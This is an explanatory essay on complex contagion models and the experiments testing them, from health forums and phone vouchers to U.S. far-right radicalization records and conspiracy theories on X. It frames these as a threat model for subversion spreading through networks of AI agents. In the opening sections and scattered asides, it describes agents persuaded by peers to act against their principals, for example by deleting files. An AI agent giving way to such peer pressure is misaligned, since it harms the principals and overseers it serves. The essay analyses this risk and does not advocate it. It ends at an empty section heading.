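# Complex contagion, radicalization and the spread of subversion in networks of AI agents

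## What simple and complex contagion are

In the study of networks, contagion is the spread of something, such as a virus, a rumour, a fashion or a willingness to join a riot, through contact between members of a population. In a simple contagion, such as the spread of a cold, one contact with a carrier can be enough, and each further contact is another independent chance of transmission. In a complex contagion, a member adopts only after contact with several others who have adopted, or at least becomes much more likely to adopt after such contact. Sociologists have argued that behaviour that involves sacrifice or danger, such as joining a protest that the police may break up, often spreads this way.

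The distinction now matters for software too. An AI agent is a language model that acts on its own over many steps, using tools (such as a web browser or a command line), some memory, and messages to and from others. Its principals are those it works for, such as the company that runs it or the person who gave it the task. Agents that work in groups read one another's messages, which makes them open to subversion. An agent is subverted when messages from other agents or from an attacker lead it to act against the principals it was serving. For example, an agent is subverted if another agent persuades it to delete its principals' files, but not if it deletes them by mistake.

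If a single message can subvert an agent, subversion spreads like a cold, and one bad agent in a well-connected group is a serious threat. If agents give way only when several peers press them, a lone bad agent will mostly fail, and the danger is in tightly knit groups, where several peers can press the same agent.

### Networks and their layout

A network consists of nodes, which here stand for people or agents, and ties between pairs of nodes that can influence each other. Two nodes with a tie are contacts, or neighbours. A node's degree is the number of its contacts, and a hub is a node with far more contacts than most. Clustering is the extent to which a node's contacts are also contacts of one another, measured as the fraction of pairs of its contacts that have a tie.

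A network's topology is the pattern of ties among its members. Among AI agents, it is determined by who can exchange messages with whom, and somebody has usually chosen it. For instance, a developer can route all messages through one coordinating agent or let all agents read a shared message board. A population is well mixed if anyone can interact with anyone else. The members who have adopted at the start are the seed, and the series of adoptions they set off is a cascade.

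### Independent exposures

The rule for a simple contagion is short. Suppose that each adopting contact passes the thing on with probability p, independently of the others. One contact fails to do so with probability 1 − p, and all m contacts fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that a node with m adopting contacts adopts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.2, this gives 20% for one contact, 36% for two and 49% for three. Each additional contact raises the chance by less than the one before. The adoption curve plots this chance against the number of adopting contacts.

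A rising adoption curve is therefore not evidence of complex contagion. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, illustrate this with coin tosses: two tosses produce at least one head 75% of the time and one toss only 50%, though neither toss affects the other. A contagion is complex when there is reinforcement, meaning that the second or a later adopting contact has more effect than it would if exposures were independent. In their model, each adopting contact succeeds with a base probability until the number of different adopting contacts reaches a threshold. The contact that reaches the threshold and all later ones succeed with a higher probability. If the two probabilities are equal, the model reduces to the formula above. The table compares three rules; in the middle one, the first contact succeeds with probability 0.2 and every later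 one with probability 0.8.

| Adopting contacts | Independent exposures | With reinforcement from the second contact | Strict threshold of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 99% | 100% |

With two contacts, reinforcement adds 48 percentage points here, the difference between 36% and 84%. To demonstrate reinforcement in a real population, a researcher has to measure the effect of one contact alone and then show that two contacts have a larger effect than the formula predicts.

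*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), which set out the theory of complex contagion, counts sources rather than exposures. Five messages from one agent are five exposures but only one source. A weakly infectious disease may take many exposures to catch, but all of them can come from the same child. Hearing an urban legend again from the same friend adds little to its credibility, while hearing it from several people makes it seem less like one person's invention.

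Centola and Macy offer four reasons why adoption might require several sources. The benefit may depend on how many people take part, as in a strike, where those who walk out early carry most of the risk. A claim or product may lack credibility until others have adopted it; in one study they cite, doctors held back from medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. A movement can look more legitimate to a bystander whose friends take part. Emotion can also build up in a gathering. It isn't obvious which of these could affect a language model. An agent has no friends who might shun it, but it may well treat agreement among its peers as evidence.

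### Thresholds

In an older line of work, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining in as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. This is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A rioter, for example, is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd than alone.

His example is a square with 100 people in it. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window whatever the others do. One has a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The instigator brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator breaks the window and nobody follows.

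In general, if F(x) is the share of the crowd whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Small changes in the thresholds can greatly change the outcome. Granovetter took thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25 people and gradually widened the curve. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the crowd did. Likewise, if hundreds of AI agents join in a single incident, it doesn't follow that each of them was easy to sway.

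In Granovetter's basic model, everyone watches everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) puts thresholds on a network, where each node watches only its own contacts and adopts once a certain fraction of them has adopted. The effect of one contact adopting depends on how many of the others have adopted, which the formula for independent exposures does not allow.

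Watts studied sparse random networks, where ties form by chance. Two members of a small seed of initial adopters almost never share a contact in these networks, so a cascade can begin only among nodes that a single adopting contact can tip into adopting. If the threshold is 18% of contacts, those are the nodes with five contacts or fewer, because one in five is 20% and one in six is under 17%. Large cascades therefore need enough ties to link many of the nodes together, but not so many that one contact can tip hardly any of them. At this threshold, the average number of contacts must be between about one and about six. Near the upper limit, adoption from nearly every seed dies out at once, but a rare seed that looked no different beforehand spreads adoption to almost the whole network.

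Extra ties have this protective effect only because Watts's threshold is a fraction of a node's contacts, so each contact who has not adopted makes adoption less likely. If the threshold were a number of contacts, non-adopters would not matter and extra ties could only increase exposure. A node with four contacts needs two adopters whether the threshold is "two" or "half", but a hub with 100 contacts needs two under the first rule and fifty under the second. Modellers most often use a count, and call this k-complex contagion. Sharma and Singh (2026), in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, argue for a fraction because it lets a node at the edge of a network, with few contacts, adopt after very few of them have. If an agent reads messages from 200 peers, three who urge an action may be enough to meet a count threshold, but they are only 1.5% of the group under a fractional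 one.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be exact. If a threshold is blurred, the probability of adoption plotted against the number of exposures forms an S that is almost flat at first, steep around the threshold, and flat again near certainty. When exposures act independently, the curve has no flat beginning, because the first exposure adds more than any later one. An experiment should test for this difference in shape. The total number of adopters plotted against time can also form an S, but Centola and Macy note that this is common to both kinds of contagion, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

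### Long ties and wide bridges

The standard view of how a network's layout affects spread came from work on simple contagion. Granovetter argued in 1973 that anything travels further through weak ties, those between acquaintances, because acquaintances tend to move in different circles. In 1998 Watts and the mathematician Steven Strogatz showed that adding a few random ties to a highly clustered network makes it nearly as quick to cross as a fully random one. Centola and Macy used the Watts-Strogatz model but changed one assumption by raising the threshold above one.

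A long tie connects two nodes whose surroundings are otherwise far apart, so the two have no contacts in common. This makes it good for spreading news, because it reaches people who haven't already heard the news from a shared contact. But a single long tie can't spread a behaviour that requires two adopting contacts, because it gives the node at the far end only one. Complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two neighbourhoods.

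The number of ties a contagion needs to spread from one neighbourhood to another depends on its threshold. If adoption requires *a* contacts who have already adopted, the first adopter in the new neighbourhood needs *a* ties to the old one. The second needs only *a* − 1, because the first adopter is also one of its contacts, and so on down to 1. The total is *a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1, or *a*(*a* + 1)/2, which is one tie when *a* is 1, three when *a* is 2 and six when *a* is 3. Random rewiring easily produces single long ties, but it very rarely places three between the same two neighbourhoods.

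### A ring of 100

In an example network, 100 nodes form a ring, and each is tied to the two nearest nodes on each side, so every node has degree four. Clustering is high because three of the six pairs among a node's four contacts are tied to each other. The seed is two adjacent nodes that have already adopted, and any other node is certain to adopt once enough of its contacts have.

If one contact is enough for a node to adopt, the contagion advances two places in each direction every round. Four nodes adopt per round, so the 98 nodes that haven't adopted at the start all do so within 25 rounds. If two contacts are necessary, the node next to the seeds on each side adopts in the first round, because it has ties to both seeds. The node beyond it has a tie to only one seed, so it can't adopt yet. The contagion therefore advances only one place per round on each side and takes 49 rounds to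 reach the whole ring.

If the same number of ties is placed at random, clustering falls to a few per cent and distances shrink. Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* gives the typical number of steps between two nodes of a random network as log n / log z, for n nodes of average degree z. For 100 nodes of degree four that is 3.3, so a contagion that needs only one contact spreads in a handful of rounds.

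The two-contact contagion usually stops at once, because it can spread only to a node with ties to both seeds. Each seed has three other contacts, and if these are drawn independently from the remaining 98 nodes, the two sets overlap only about 9% of the time. (If every node must have exactly four contacts, this falls to about 7%, since a node that has used one tie on the first seed has three left for the second.) Even if a third node adopts, the chance of reaching a fourth is similar.

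The ring is also fragile. A two-contact contagion needs bridges of at least three ties, and when each node has four contacts, the bridges along the ring have exactly three. Removing one tie stops the spread at that point, though the contagion can still reach the other side by going around the ring in the opposite direction. Removing one tie on each side of the seed keeps the contagion from reaching the part of the ring beyond the two cuts. When each node has ten contacts, the bridges have 15 ties, 12 more than needed, and some of those can become long ties without stopping the spread.

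Centola and Macy found the same pattern in simulations on a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight neighbors each, where they rewired a growing share of the ties at random. Contagions that needed one contact only got faster. Those that needed two gained nothing from the first few rewired ties, then sped up, then slowed down, and failed once about a tenth of the ties were random. Those that needed three failed once around 3% were random. Each run reached either at least 99% of the nodes or fewer than 1%.

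Hubs greatly help diseases spread, but they did little for complex contagion. Centola and Macy tried a network in which most nodes had fewer than five contacts and a few had over 100. A contagion that required two adopting contacts almost always failed there once more than one tie in a thousand was random. A hub that has adopted is still only one source to each of its contacts. They allow an exception for a hub that can get its contacts to adopt on its own, and an agent that assigns tasks to other agents might be such a hub.

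When adoption is a matter of chance, clustering helps less than the ring suggests. Clustered ties provide reinforcement, but many of their exposures reach nodes that have already adopted, while random ties reach nodes that haven't. Wan and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a wide range of base and reinforced probabilities. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of that range, mainly where one contact almost never works and several almost always do. If a single contact sometimes succeeds, random ties usually do as well or better, with or without reinforcement. The theory therefore makes a strong prediction only for contagions with a sharp threshold, and experiments on people have since tested it.

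Later work has also changed the idea of a wide bridge. *Complex contagions* (2022), a survey chapter, describes wide bridges that are not local but connect distant groups of peers on sites like Facebook. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) shows that moving a single tie can leave a bridge that a contagion can cross in only one direction, even though every tie in it runs both ways. When a contagion needs more reinforcement, its routes become more asymmetric, and it tends more to spread from the edge of a network towards the well-connected core. One group of agents might therefore be able to subvert another that could not subvert it in return.

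### Two questions for every case

To understand how something spreads among people or agents, we need to know the adoption curve and who sees whom. Working out the curve requires the effect of a single contact, the effect of a second and third from different sources, and some idea of whether contacts who haven't adopted also matter. Who sees whom matters because the two-contact rule that filled the ring in 49 rounds usually failed to spread in a random network with the same number of nodes and ties. In a group where everyone sees everyone, two initial adopters would satisfy that rule for all the others in the first round, and an observer could easily mistake the result for a simple contagion.

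## The 2010 health-forum experiment and later tests of clustering

People who share many friends also tend to be alike, so when they take up the same habit, it is hard to tell whether the structure of their network played a part. Centola (2010) avoided this problem in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* by designing the networks first and then assigning strangers to them.

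Centola recruited 1,528 people from websites about health. Each created an anonymous profile and received a fixed set of "health buddies" from among the other participants. Buddies couldn't contact one another, but they received emails about each other's activities. Centola studied the spread of one behaviour, registering for an online forum where members could find and rate health resources. Only participants knew of the forum or could access it, so all encouragement to join came from the emails. Whenever someone registered, each of that person's buddies received an invitation, so a participant with three registered buddies got three invitations.

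Centola randomly assigned each participant to a clustered network, where buddies had other buddies in common, or a random one. He made each random network by rewiring the ties of a clustered one, keeping the network's size and each member's number of buddies the same. Participants saw only their own buddies and couldn't add ties. Of the six pairs of networks, one had 98 members per network and three had 128, and everyone in these four pairs had six buddies. The other two pairs had 144 members per network, each with eight buddies. In each network, one randomly chosen seed sent the first invitations, and the process ran for three weeks.

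On average, 53.77% of the members of clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.26% in random networks. Adoption was also more than four times faster in the clustered networks, which gained about one new member an hour, compared with one every four hours and twenty minutes in the random networks. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Centola and Macy's 2007 theory predicted this outcome for a complex contagion, and researchers have since repeated the comparison with AI agents.

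### Second and third invitations

Participants were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after only one. A third invitation raised the likelihood again, but by less. Further invitations had no detectable effect, but few people received that many. Those who joined after more invitations were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation came back, compared with more than 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three.

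The figures for individuals are weaker evidence than the comparison of networks, because Centola randomised the networks but not the number of invitations each person received. Their meaning also depends on how long an invitation has an effect. If the effect lasts for days, two independent invitations would double the rate of registration without any reinforcement. If an invitation has an effect only when it arrives, a second independent one would leave the rate unchanged, so a rise would indicate reinforcement. Emails are probably closer to the second case. The network comparison doesn't depend on this distinction, because clustering should have slowed the spread if invitations had acted independently.

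Registering was easy, and Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for vaccinations, diets and other behaviours that take time or cause discomfort. The buddies were strangers who never spoke to each other, so we can't tell from the experiment how friendship would have changed the result.

But one invitation was sometimes enough. Each network began with one seed, so the first person to join after it could have had only one registered buddy. Wan and colleagues point out that with a strict threshold of two, nothing would have spread in either kind of network.

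### A little one-contact adoption

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024) shows mathematically that such adoptions can reverse the advantage of clustering. The study starts with a two-contact contagion on a ring like the one described earlier, with four contacts per node, then keeps each node's ties to its immediate neighbours and replaces the rest with random long ties. A strict two-contact contagion can't fill the rewired ring. The study then also gives a node with one adopting contact a small probability, q, of adopting in each round.

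The contagion then spreads slowly along the ring through these rare adoptions, leaving an unbroken run of adopters. Each node in the run has about two long ties, most of which end at distant nodes that have no other adopting contact. Once the run is long enough, two of its long ties will probably end at the same distant node. That node then has two adopting contacts, so it adopts and brings the contagion to a new part of the ring.

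A run of L adopters has about 2L long ties, which make about 2L² pairs. Each pair has about one chance in n of meeting at the same node, where n is the number of nodes in the network, so the run must reach a length of around √n before a meeting becomes likely. Since the run grows at a rate proportional to q, reaching that length takes on the order of √n/q rounds, whereas the original ring takes between n/4 and n/2 rounds to fill. For large networks, long ties therefore speed up the contagion if q is well above 1/√n.

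In a network of a million nodes, 1/√n is 0.1%. Higher thresholds require more one-contact adoption. For a threshold of θ contacts, q must be well above n^(−1/θ), which is 1% for a million nodes and a threshold of three. In simulations with 1,000 nodes and a threshold of two, Eckles and colleagues found that contagion spread faster on the rewired ring once q exceeded 0.74%.

These probabilities are small, but they apply in every round. With q at 0.74%, a node that has one adopting contact for 100 rounds has a 52% chance of adopting. The argument therefore assumes that adopters keep influencing their contacts and that adoption lasts. If nodes reconsider every round and easily drop out, the run of adopters breaks up before its long ties can meet. Centola and Macy had tested thresholds with some randomness and still found that clustering helped, but nodes in that test could drop out at any time.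 An AI agent that loses its memory between tasks may also revert, but that would not restore any files it had deleted.

Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks from 175 villages in China, 77 in India and 17 in Uganda, and on Facebook friendships at 40 American colleges. A person with two adopting contacts always adopted, and a person with one had a 5% chance of adopting. Rewiring a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of the network in every set of networks. Adding random ties also sped up the contagion more than adding ties between people who already had a friend in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random had a larger effect than adding 25% more between people with a common friend. The direction of the effect was the same when one adopting contact gave only a 0.1% chance of adoption, and when the threshold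 was half of a person's contacts.

None of this contradicts Centola's data, since clustering can still win if adoption after one contact is rare enough.

### One friend or two with a coupon

Few experiments have measured the effect of a second contact by assigning it at random. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) did so in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, using a marketing campaign for a mobile data product in a phone network of 48 million users. Two users counted as friends if they had called or texted each other within a three-month period. The campaign encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a voucher with their friends, so whether someone had one or two encouraged friends was random. People learned of the voucher only if their friends told them, which is more realistic than Centola's automatic emails but harder to control.

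Most of the encouraged customers never redeemed a voucher, so Lee and colleagues used the random encouragement to estimate the effect of having friends who did. In about 2.5 million observations, one such friend raised the chance of redeeming a voucher within a week by 1.0 percentage point, and two raised it by 6.0. If each friend had independently had a 1% chance of prompting a redemption, two friends would have raised it by only 1.99 points, and a 6-point increase would have taken about six friends.

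The estimate for two friends is imprecise because few people had two friends who redeemed. Its standard error of 1.2 points implies a range of roughly 3.6% to 8.4%, all of it above the figure for independent exposures. The excess was already present in the first six hours, when the voucher had little time to arrive indirectly. This is better evidence of reinforcement in individuals than Centola's, since it comes from real friendships and an explicit comparison with independent exposures. However, the product was cheap, and about 94% of people with two friends who redeemed did not redeem the voucher themselves.

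The effect also depended on embeddedness, meaning how many friends two people have in common relative to how many they have in total. One encouraged friend with no friends in common had no measurable effect, while two such friends raised redemption by about 0.2 points. Both effects grew with embeddedness. Shared friends passing the voucher along is an unlikely explanation, because it requires two unlikely adoptions in a row and friends had fewer than three friends in common on average. Lee and colleagues conclude that embedded relationships are probably stronger. This finding is less secure than the effect of the second friend, because the experiment did not randomize who shared friends with whom.

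Although reinforcement was strong in individuals, pairs of friends were not a good target for marketing. If each of two friends redeems with a probability of 10%, both do so only 1% of the time. And among people with a tie to at least one of the chosen customers, only 2.2% had ties to two. In simulations, outbreaks with moderate reinforcement grew much like simple contagions, because double exposures are rare while adopters are few. An outbreak that grows like a simple contagion may therefore still involve reinforcement.

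Not all of the spread was between friends. A few customers posted their voucher codes to an online community, and four of these codes had 10 to 50 times as many redemptions as the others. Lee and colleagues excluded these four from the analysis because they were studying influence between friends, but a study of how far the voucher could spread would have to include them.

### When clustering helps

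In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Wan and colleagues worked out the trade-off between reaching new people and reinforcing those already reached. Suppose that every node has six contacts and the seeds are two adjacent nodes. In a clustered ring, the seeds reach six other nodes, four of which are tied to both seeds. In a large random network, they usually reach ten, each tied to only one seed.

In their model, p₁ is the base probability that an exposure succeeds and p₂ is the higher, reinforced one. In a random network almost nobody meets two adopters early on, so p₂ hardly matters. A new adopter has k − 1 contacts who haven't adopted, where k is the number of contacts per node, and must on average convert at least one of them. If adopters influence their contacts for T rounds, the contagion sustains itself when p₁ is above

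1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

In a clustered ring, the two seeds must produce at least two new adopters between them. When reinforcement begins with the second contact and adopters are influential for one round, this requires

2p₁ + (k − 2)[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] ≥ 2

The two nodes tied to one seed contribute the 2p₁, and the k − 2 nodes tied to both contribute the rest. Clustering makes a contagion spread further only if p₁ is too low for it to spread through the random network and p₂ is high enough for it to spread around the ring. The table gives these limits for three neighbourhood sizes.

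| Contacts per node | p₁ must be below, if adopters are influential for one round | p₁ must be below, if they are influential for five rounds | p₂ must be at least, if p₁ is zero and influence lasts one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 2% | 25% |

The required p₂ falls as p₁ rises. With six contacts, it is 50% when p₁ is zero and 39% when p₁ is 10%. These are minimum values from the formula, and the clustered networks in the simulations needed somewhat higher probabilities. For clustering to win by at least five percentage points, p₂ also had to be at least 1.9 times p₁, a ratio that Wan and colleagues say real behaviour rarely exceeds.

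Whether clustering helps a contagion spread depends heavily on how long adopters stay influential. If they never stop, almost any chance of adoption after a single contact lets the contagion fill both clustered and random networks, and it fills the random ones sooner, as Eckles and colleagues found. Clustering then has the advantage only if adoption after a single contact is practically impossible. A message to an AI agent may stay in a log or on a shared board long after its sender has finished. If the agent keeps rereading the message, and each reading is another chance for it to persuade the agent, long ties should have the advantage.

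Centola's experiment had the opposite conditions. Wan and colleagues simulated it on networks of the same kind, with one seed and adopters who influenced others for only one or two rounds, since an email is soon buried under newer ones. Clustering helped over a larger part of the range than in their main model, because influence was short, participants had few buddies and the network was a two-dimensional grid. For some intermediate probabilities, single runs varied so much that either layout could do better. Centola had only six pairs of networks, so luck may have affected his result, but the main doubt is how far it extends to behaviours with more contacts or longer influence.

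The coupon experiment is a borderline case. A second friend's influence was about five times the first's, which easily meets the 1.9 requirement. But customers had an average of 65 contacts, so a one-contact probability of only about 1.6% would sustain the spread in a random network. The measured effect of one friend was 1.0 percentage points, and a random network would suffice if customers kept sharing for even twice as long as the experiment measured. The formula also treats all ties as equally strong. In the coupon data, friends with more friends in common had more influence, which would give clustered networks an advantage that the model does not include.

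## Far-right radicalization in the United States, 2005 to 2017

The theory of complex contagion should fit extremism better than it fits health forums or coupons, because people can lose their friends, jobs and freedom over extremist beliefs. Researchers can't ethically repeat Centola's experiment with such beliefs, so they mostly study records of people who have already radicalized. *Extremist ideology as a complex contagion* (Youngblood, 2020) used these records to conclude that far-right ideology in the United States needs reinforcement to spread. The records show that cases cluster in space and time, but not that reinforcement is the cause.

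### The people in the database

The cases come from Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS), an anonymized database that a research consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from public sources. It covers people who radicalized in the United States and were arrested or indicted for ideologically motivated crimes, died as a result of such crimes, or had direct links to a violent extremist organization. Youngblood selected the 416 people on the far right whose activity came to light between 2005 and 2017 and for whom PIRUS gave at least a town or city. Of these, 94% were men, 58.4% belonged to a formal or informal extremist group, and 30.5% had planned attacks that they expected to kill people.

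Each person counts as one event, recorded by the date and place their activity or plot came to light. They may have adopted the ideology years earlier, and Youngblood had to assume they did so in the same area. The data don't include who knew whom, so any evidence of contagion has to come from the pattern of dates and places.

### How one event raises the rate of others

Youngblood used a self-exciting model, in which each event raises the expected rate of further events nearby for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Meyer, Elias and Höhle (2012), in *A space-time conditional intensity model for invasive meningococcal disease occurrence*, developed this version to study a bacterial infection in Germany. The expected rate of events at place s and time t is

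background(s, t) + Σ exp(ηⱼ) · g(t − tⱼ) · f(distance from s to sⱼ)

The background term covers events that would happen without contagion. It is proportional to population density and varies with local conditions such as poverty. The sum runs over earlier events, with event j at time tⱼ and place sⱼ. The functions g and f describe how an event's influence changes with time and distance, and exp(ηⱼ) lets some events have more influence than others. In Youngblood's version, influence lasts up to two years and reaches up to 400 km.

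For example, suppose the background rate in an area is 0.10 events a year and each recent event nearby adds 0.05. The rate is then 0.15 after one event, 0.20 after two and 0.25 after three.

### Poverty, groups and social media

Youngblood tried every combination of predictors and kept the model with the best balance of fit and simplicity. The table gives that model's main estimates. A rate ratio is the factor that multiplies the background rate, or an event's influence, when the predictor rises by one unit.

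| Predictor | What it changes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate (county) | Background | 1.052 | 1.02–1.09 |
| Hate groups per million residents (state) | Background | 1.191 | 1.12–1.27 |
| Unemployment rate (county) | Background | 0.871 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Republican share of the vote (county) | Background | 0.969 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Person belonged to an extremist group | Influence of the event | 4.563 | 1.57–13.28 |
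| Social media played a role | Influence of the event | 2.722 | 1.55–4.76 |

If the unit for poverty is a percentage point, a county with ten points more poverty has a background rate about 66% higher. Higher unemployment was associated with a lower rate, and Youngblood suggests that people may be most disillusioned where jobs are plentiful but poverty persists. These estimates describe counties, so they can't show that poor people are more likely to radicalize. In *Far-Right Online Radicalization*, Marwick, Clancy and Furl reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that poverty does not cause radicalization.

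An event that involved a group member raised the later rate about 4.6 times as much as one that involved a non-member, though the uncertainty interval is very wide. The ratio for social media is 2.7, but PIRUS had no information on social media for 54.8% of the sample. Youngblood counted these people as "no", so about four in five of the "no" cases were unknown. The result held when Youngblood used statistical estimates for the missing data instead.

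Adding whether a plot succeeded and how many people it was likely to kill did not improve the model. If people were copying attacks they had seen in the news, successful and deadly plots should have had more influence. Youngblood therefore attributes the clusters to activism and organizing.

### A reproduction number below one

In the fitted model, each event triggers an average of 0.31 later events. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R₀. To test whether chance could explain this value, Youngblood shuffled the dates of the events 1,000 times, left the places unchanged and refitted the model each time. The fit succeeded for 739 of the shuffled data sets, and R₀ was significantly higher in the real data than in those sets (p < 0.01).

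Because the R₀ of 0.31 is less than one, Youngblood argues that extremist ideologies "behave like complex contagions that require reinforcement for transmission". Seasonal influenza, which can spread through a population, has an R₀ of about 1.28.

This doesn't follow, because R₀ measures how much something spreads, not how many contacts each adoption takes. A simple contagion with an R₀ of 0.31 also dies out: the first event leads to 0.31 others on average, those lead to about 0.10 more, and the expected total is 1.45 events. A complex contagion can reach everyone, as the two-contact contagion did on the ring of 100 nodes. Meyer and colleagues applied their model to two strains of meningococcal bacteria and found R₀ values of 0.25 and 0.11, both lower than Youngblood's, even though a single carrier can spread the bacteria in droplets.

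R₀ also depends on which cases enter the data. Suppose each radicalized person converts two others, but only one in ten of those commits a crime that puts them in PIRUS. Each person in the database would then directly produce only 0.2 others in it, even though the belief was spreading fast.

The model couldn't have detected reinforcement, because it only adds up the influence of past events. Two identical events raise the rate by twice as much as one, as independent exposures would. Youngblood used the fitted model to simulate the last six months of the study period, and the average number of simulated events closely matched the actual number. A model without reinforcement therefore describes these data fairly well.

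### Other reasons for clusters

Even the evidence for contagion of any kind is weaker than the significance test suggests, because local risk factors can produce patterns that look like contagion. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) studied this problem in crime data in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*. One burglary may raise the risk of another, for example because the burglar returns, or both may happen because something about the neighbourhood attracts burglars. In their simulations, leaving out a local risk factor could make the effect of one burglary on the next look larger than it was.

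Youngblood included many local conditions in the background, and shuffling the dates guards against causes that differ between places but stay constant over time, though not against temporary local causes such as a rally or a bitter dispute. People with similar views who live near one another might all react to such an event without influencing each other. Youngblood's definition of a contagion effect includes regional clusters set off by elections, demonstrations or policies. The model's contagion component rose sharply around 2016, probably because of the presidential election, which the whole country experienced at once.

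Police work could also produce clusters. After one arrest, investigators may look for the person's associates, who are easier to find if the person belonged to a group. That would make group members' events appear more influential even if nobody had recruited anyone. Youngblood acknowledges that law enforcement effort may have biased the database.

Youngblood first modelled the influence of an event with smooth curves, which fell to almost nothing at around two days and two kilometres. Youngblood rejected these curves as unrealistic and suspected that they reflected the small random shifts used to separate events with the same date or place. But joint arrests would also produce a very steep curve, because PIRUS lists each member of a group separately.

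### How a mixture of simple contagions can look complex

A researcher could add a reinforcement term to the model and see whether the fit improves. But an improvement would be hard to interpret, because differences between places can look like reinforcement. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard, 2023) explains how this happens.

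In a hypothetical set of many towns, an ideology spreads as a simple contagion. In 99% of the towns, each extremist converts any given resident at a rate of 1 per unit of time. In the other 1%, the rate is 10, perhaps because a skilled organizer lives there. Within each town, a second or third extremist raises a resident's rate of conversion by exactly as much as the first.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know which towns are fast and groups them by their number of extremists. A town needs two conversions to go from one extremist to three, and each happens ten times as quickly in a fast town. The ratio of fast to slow towns is therefore a hundred times higher among towns with three extremists than among towns with one. The table follows from St-Onge and colleagues' formula for the early stage of an outbreak that can barely sustain itself.

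| Extremists in the town | Share of these towns that are fast | Average rate per extremist | Total rate for a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 91% | 9.2 | 36.8 |

No resident has a threshold. The number of extremists only indicates what kind of town it is, but this makes residents appear to resist one or two extremists and give in to three or four.

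The tenfold difference in this example is close to Youngblood's estimates, in which an event that involves both group membership and social media has about 12 times the influence of one that involves neither. Given the make-up of the sample, an average R₀ of 0.31 implies roughly 0.8 later events for each event that involves both and 0.06 for each that involves neither.

St-Onge and colleagues also simulated simple contagions on real records of contacts between high-school students and emails at a research institution. They then estimated how the infection rate grew with the number of infected people in a group, ignoring the differences between groups. Every simulation appeared to involve reinforcement. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows that this illusion of reinforcement can arise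 even if each additional adopter has less effect than the one before. In one example, groups of 20 appeared to have a threshold at about nine adopters, although the adoption rate in every group rose more slowly with each additional adopter.

One way to detect the problem may be to compare two measures of the effect of an additional adopter. In the towns above, the total rate is 12.9 higher in towns with three extremists than in towns with two. But in the towns with three, the third extremist added only 5.5 on average. If all towns were alike, the two figures would be the same, with or without reinforcement. Calculating the second figure requires following the same towns over time or knowing how they differ. Experiments avoid this difficulty by assigning the number of adopting contacts at random, as the coupon campaign in effect did.

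### Conspiracy theories on X

Data on individuals can bring us closer to estimating an adoption curve. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.6 million posts by 7,416 Twitter (now X) users from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used language models to identify posts that endorsed one of 15 conspiracy theories rather than just mentioning or mocking it. For each user and theory, they counted how many of the user's network neighbours had shared the theory in the previous 14 days.

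Additional neighbours raised the rate at which users adopted their first conspiracy theory, but the effect soon levelled off. For later theories, the rate rose more steadily, and with four or more neighbours it was almost double the rate with one. Tschofenig and colleagues conclude that adoption resembles a complex contagion mainly after the first theory.

However, independent exposures could also produce a doubling, so it doesn't demonstrate reinforcement. Four independent neighbours should add four times as much to the rate as one does, but the total rate would double rather than quadruple if two-thirds of the rate with one neighbour came from elsewhere, such as television or other websites.

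A user's earlier beliefs had a much larger effect. Just after endorsing a first theory, users adopted another at nearly 20 times the rate of those who had endorsed none. The rate took about 17 days to return to normal after the first theory and about 38 days after the seventh. Users who already believe several theories may also have more neighbours who share them, and a hidden difference like this can be mistaken for reinforcement.

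*Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review, describes models that give a reason to expect the opposite order. In these models, people hold sets of connected beliefs, and an idea spreads easily if it fits those beliefs but needs strong reinforcement if it would overturn them. Someone's first conspiracy theory should then require more reinforcement than later ones. The study of X may not be a fair test of this. All its users entered the sample through the hashtags #coronahoax or #virushoax, so even their first recorded theory may have fitted what they already believed.

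### Gaming talk and politics on Discord

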